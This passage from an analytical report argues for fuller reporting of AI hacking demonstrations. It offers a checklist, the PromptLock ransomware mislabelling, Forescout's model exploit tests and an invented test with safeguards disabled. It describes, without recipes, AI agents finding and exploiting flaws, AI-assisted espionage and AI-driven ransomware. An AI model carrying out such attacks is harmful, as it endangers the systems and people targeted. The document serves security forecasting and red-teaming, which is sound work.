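There are also very few cases from which to estimate the lag between unassisted success and reported criminal use without supervision. The table gives five months for known flaws and perhaps seven for intrusion. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then dividing the first by the second. If a lag of seven months or less counts as a success, two out of two gives a 75% chance that the next lag will be that short. This is probably too high, since both abilities are in the table partly because criminals have already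 used them.

The missed capability forecasts are also not all independent. The *International AI Safety Report*'s explanation and the March 2026 extrapolation both became outdated largely because a few models released in 2026 were unexpectedly strong. If the next models are weaker than expected, several forecasts that now look too slow could all turn out to be too fast. The rows for known flaws and intrusion are not independent either, because both take their date of criminal use from exploit_agent.

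## How to report a demonstration

Much of the uncertainty about demonstrations and real attacks comes from facts that somebody knew but did not publish. Kettle did not say how many times he ran each version of his test, and Anthropic did not say how often the operators in the 2025 espionage campaign rejected Claude's proposals. Each could have done so in one sentence without teaching attackers anything.

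### What a reader needs

| Item | What to state | What it tells a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The task, the target and what counted as success | Whether the result concerns capability, reliability, use or harm |
| Model and safeguards | The version, who can get it and which safeguards were off | Whether a criminal could use the same model |
| Prepared help | The scaffold, the plan and the choice of target, with the hours spent | Whether an attacker could copy the help |
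| Live steering | The number, kind and timing of interventions | How much of the success may depend on a person |
| Attempts | Every run, including failures, refusals and crashes | The success rate |
| Computing and cost | The token limit, running time and cost per run | Who could afford the attack, and whether a small budget explains the failures |
| Defences | Known weaknesses, starting access and monitoring | Which real targets are comparable |
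| Check of success | Who or what judged each run, and the number of false alarms | Whether the successes were real |
| Withheld material | What is missing, why and until when | What an outside reviewer should look at |

A claim about a demonstration can become stronger when other people repeat it. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that Claude Mythos "autonomously" found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic had written that the model could do this when a user directed it to, and Anthropic's researchers had worked with the model on some of the browser attacks.

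The security company Forescout reported its attempts unusually well in 2026, when it asked eight models to find serious flaws in OpenNDS, software that runs login pages on public networks. It ran each model five times and published the outcome of every run. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded three times, two other models succeeded once each, and the other five never did. If Forescout had published only each model's best run, the three successful models would have looked equal. The company also separated refusals from other failures. In another of its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex refused to write exploits, which is evidence about the model's safeguards but not about its ability.

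Teams should sort the interventions they count into a few kinds, as Yu and colleagues did. Someone should record them during the run, since the people involved may forget small hints.

### What existing standards ask for

Three fields already have relevant reporting norms, but help given to a model during a run tends to fall between them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, so that third parties have enough detail to judge the tests for themselves. It criticises reports that describe a model's score as "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were, or that do not convey how uncertain the results are. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks developers to report the limitations and uncertainty of all safety evaluations. These requirements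 are useful for hacking demonstrations too, but comparing a model's score with people's scores on the same test does not show whether anyone helped the model.

Reports of human-uplift studies usually describe the people in more detail. Aguirre and colleagues give the number of participants, their skill levels, the size of the control group, the models used and their refusal rates. They recommend that researchers standardise uplift benchmarks and that regulators require AI developers to report uplift. But uplift figures don't measure how much people add to the AI's results. A trial could measure both uplift and the human contribution by including a third group of runs in which an agent works alone with the same models.

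Threat intelligence analysts, who write about real attackers, have conventions for indicating how far to trust a finding. ZeroFox's *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026), a short notice from a security company, begins with a label for who may share it, a rating of how critical the threat is, and a warning that ZeroFox cannot always verify its sources independently. In a November 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group classified each AI-enabled malicious program as either "Experimental" or "Observed in operations".

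Analysts use standard words for probability. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre follows a government yardstick that ties phrases such as "unlikely", "realistic possibility" and "almost certain" to ranges of percentages. Analysts rate confidence separately, to describe the quality of the evidence. For example, ESET reports that Ukraine's computer emergency team attributed attacks to a Russian group with "medium confidence", which was a rating of its evidence for who was responsible. A team reporting a demonstration could use both conventions by writing that its agent would probably succeed against similar networks, but that it has low confidence in this because it tested only one.

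None of these labels covers the division of work between people and AI, and the ATT&CK catalogue has no category for it either. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* comes closer by proposing to test models, tools and the software coordinating them as one system. Testers would measure what the system can achieve, how its actions appear in the AI provider's records, and which changes to the model or its access alter the outcome. These tests would reveal more about autonomy if testers also removed the people who check the system's results.

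### The prototype that became an attack

On 25 August 2025, researchers at the security company ESET found ransomware on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to scan. It used a freely downloadable OpenAI model to write its malicious scripts as it ran. Two days later, ESET (2025) announced it as PromptLock, the first AI-powered ransomware. ESET called it a proof of concept but added that "the threat it represents is very real".

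PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University (NYU). CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that the researchers uploaded it during final testing, and iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that they had not clearly marked its academic origin. ESET added a correction to its original post on 3 September but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of the NYU origin two days after its announcement, which would mean the correction took several more days to appear.

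iTnews also reports that ESET had judged the files to be working ransomware made by criminals. ESET's announcement doesn't support this, since it already described a proof of concept. The stronger claim spread through news coverage. CyberScoop had first reported that ESET claimed to have found AI-powered ransomware "in the wild", a phrase that normally means attackers are using it.

The first label kept spreading after corrections. Infosecurity Magazine updated its article, and the OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, correctly classifies the prototype as a "hazard" that has harmed nobody. But the database automatically labelled two related news items, dated 5 and 6 September, as incidents involving actual harm. In November, Google listed PromptLock as an experimental proof of concept, but under the heading "Threat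 Actors Developing Novel AI Capabilities" and without mentioning NYU. The same day, SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025), a story about attackers deploying AI-enabled malware "in active operations", named PromptLock.

The foreword to ESET's report on the second half of 2025 says that AI-powered malware "moved from theory to reality" with PromptLock. The report mentions NYU's role two pages later. A threat summary from the cloud security company Aviatrix then presented PromptLock as part of a wave of real ransomware attacks in early 2026.

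The mistake should have affected forecasts of use much more than forecasts of capability, because the program could do the same things no matter who had written it. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the NYU team's paper, reports that the system carried out an attack autonomously, from examining a computer to writing the ransom note. The researchers had helped in advance by writing the prompts into the program. They also acknowledge that the system could not move between machines, keep its access or use advanced methods to avoid detection, and that they tested it under controlled conditions.

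The truth about PromptLock did not rule out attackers' use of such malware. Google had already seen Russian government hackers use PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in June 2025. PROMPTSTEAL queried a language model for commands that gathered documents and system information. This gives a firmer date for real use of malware that queries a model, 11 months before the May 2026 date in the earlier comparison of demonstrations and attacks.

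Confusion arose even though ESET's announcement included the words "proof of concept" from the start, so a caveat further down the page is not enough. A demonstration should be labeled as one in the headline and, where possible, in the file itself. A line in the program identifying it as NYU research would probably have prevented the confusion.

### When "still needs a human" expires

Forescout published a much more reassuring result in July 2025. Between February and April, it had tested more than 50 models on two tasks in finding a flaw in a short piece of code and two in writing an exploit. On the harder exploit task, 93% failed, and even the models that succeeded needed "substantial user guidance". Forescout concluded that models were still far from writing working exploits autonomously.

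Forescout also warned that this "may be about to change", because tasks difficult in February had become more feasible by April. Some coverage was more reassuring. *AI-driven cyberattacks remain rare as models show key flaws* (Harme, 2025) called AI-driven hacking "a future concern rather than an immediate danger". *AI Can’t Hack It—Yet* (Enterprise Security Tech, 2025) called the idea that AI could break into systems autonomously "still mostly a myth". About two months later, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that relied on Claude.

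When Forescout repeated its tests in 2026, all eight new models completed both flaw-finding tasks. Four wrote the simpler exploit autonomously, and two of those also wrote the harder one. The test setup had also changed. In 2025 a researcher carried out each model's instructions by hand, whereas in 2026 the models ran as agents that could use a terminal. Some of the skilled human help that the 2025 models seemed to need may therefore have been only typing commands.

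Forescout's results table marks the 2025 exploits as "Manual". Without that label, Google's newer model would seem to have got worse, because Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the harder exploit task in 2025 but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed it in 2026. Forescout suggests that the researcher's corrections in 2025 stopped small errors from derailing the attempt.

Official forecasts can also lose their qualifications when they are quoted. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, calls fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, which means a probability of roughly 25–35% on the government yardstick. The next sentence says that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", with no probability attached, so quoting it alone implies that there is no chance of full automation by then. The assessment also warns that "technical surprise is likely".

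A statement that AI needs human help should therefore include the date, the models and the kind of help. Forescout's 2025 finding could have been summarised as "models available in April 2025 needed a person to run commands and correct their errors". That summary would have remained true after the retest, and readers could have known to watch for models that did those tasks themselves.

### One demonstration, three summaries

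In this invented example, a security company spends 300 hours building a scaffold for a commercially available model and tests it with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The agent has to reach a payroll database on an unmonitored test network of 40 machines, one of which is unpatched. It succeeds in 3 of 20 runs alone, and in 12 of another 20 when a specialist can step in. The fastest successful run takes 38 minutes, and the average run costs $45.

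An alarmist summary might read:

> An AI agent has broken into a 40-machine network and reached its payroll database in as little as 38 minutes, at about $45 a run. It succeeded 15 times, using a model anyone can buy. Companies now face attackers who need no hacking skill.

A complacent summary of the same work might read:

> An AI agent working alone failed in 17 of 20 attacks on a small test network, even though the network was undefended and one machine was unpatched. It did better only when a human expert helped, so hacking still needs a skilled person.

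An accurate summary takes more space:

> An agent reached the payroll database on a 40-machine test network in three of 20 runs without human intervention. In another 20 runs, a specialist intervened 31 times, mostly to correct errors, and the agent succeeded 12 times. The model is publicly available for purchase, but its cyber safeguards were turned off for the tests. The scaffold took 300 hours to build. One machine was unpatched and nobody monitored the network. Runs cost $45 on average, and a program checked each success. The company has withheld the prompts and exploit code, but an outside reviewer has examined them. The tests do not show how the agent would perform against active defenders.

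All the figures in the first two summaries are correct, and only their last sentences are unsupported. The alarmist summary adds the assisted and unassisted successes together and leaves out the 25 failures, the safeguards, and the 300 hours of skilled work that went into the scaffold. The complacent summary treats a 15% success rate as failure, although the unassisted runs cost only $300 per success (20 × $45 ÷ 3). An attacker who had the scaffold and many similar targets could easily afford that. Its last sentence generalizes from one model on one network to hacking as a whole.

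The accurate summary lets a forecaster judge both whether the agent can cross such a network alone and how often it would. The three unassisted successes in 20 runs show that it can, with this scaffold. They are also strong evidence that its success rate is below 50%, because an agent with a true rate of 50% would succeed three times or fewer in 20 runs only about 0.1% of the time. The true rate is probably between 3% and 38%.

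Few people will repeat the whole accurate summary, so the headline needs the most important facts. "AI agent crossed an undefended test network alone in 3 of 20 attempts" is hardly longer than an alarmist headline.

### Openness without a recipe

Attackers can learn from exploit code, prompts and the exact wording of a specialist's hints, but forecasters rarely need any of these, so a report can usually leave them out. The NYU team withheld scripts, its program's requests to the model and records of the program's behavior. Forescout found four previously unknown flaws in OpenNDS and described them only briefly while the maintainers worked on fixes, but it still published the outcome of every run in its comparison of models.

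Counts and costs can help attackers a little by showing which models are worth trying, though the extra help is probably small for models on public sale. Forescout found that experienced criminals were already coaching newcomers on AI tools, and forum members were recommending both commercial models and ones that people can run themselves. The risk is greater when a result reveals an unexpected ability in a cheap, widely available model. In that case, a team could publish the counts immediately and name the model after its developer has had time to respond.

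Another objection is that companies gain from dramatic claims and will not volunteer facts that weaken them. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises security marketers for frequently announcing an AI-powered revolution in cybercrime. Researchers can also benefit from exaggeration. Md Raz, the NYU paper's lead author, told CyberScoop that presenting the prototype as in the wild "really made coverage widespread", and called the prototype's discovery a stroke of luck.

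A checklist can't remove this incentive, but it makes omissions easier to notice. If a company leaves the row for failed attempts empty, a journalist or customer knows to ask about them. Conference organisers could require a completed checklist before they accept a talk. Companies do sometimes publish results that work against their marketing. Forescout, which sells security products, did so in 2025.

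A company could still fill in the list dishonestly, so important claims need an outside check. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends sharing documented risks with regulators or internal review boards, and with auditors and red teamers (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses). After its agents acted against real people and organisations, AISI made the number of runs public, warned GitHub before publishing its account of what happened, and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

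Such reviews can be limited by time, as when METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI, or by what the company chooses to show. Choosing runs at random helps with both problems. If a team had concealed human steering in 10% of several hundred runs, a reviewer who read the complete logs of 20 random runs would have about an 88% chance of seeing at least one of them. The reviewer could then say publicly whether the counts were right without releasing anything from the logs.
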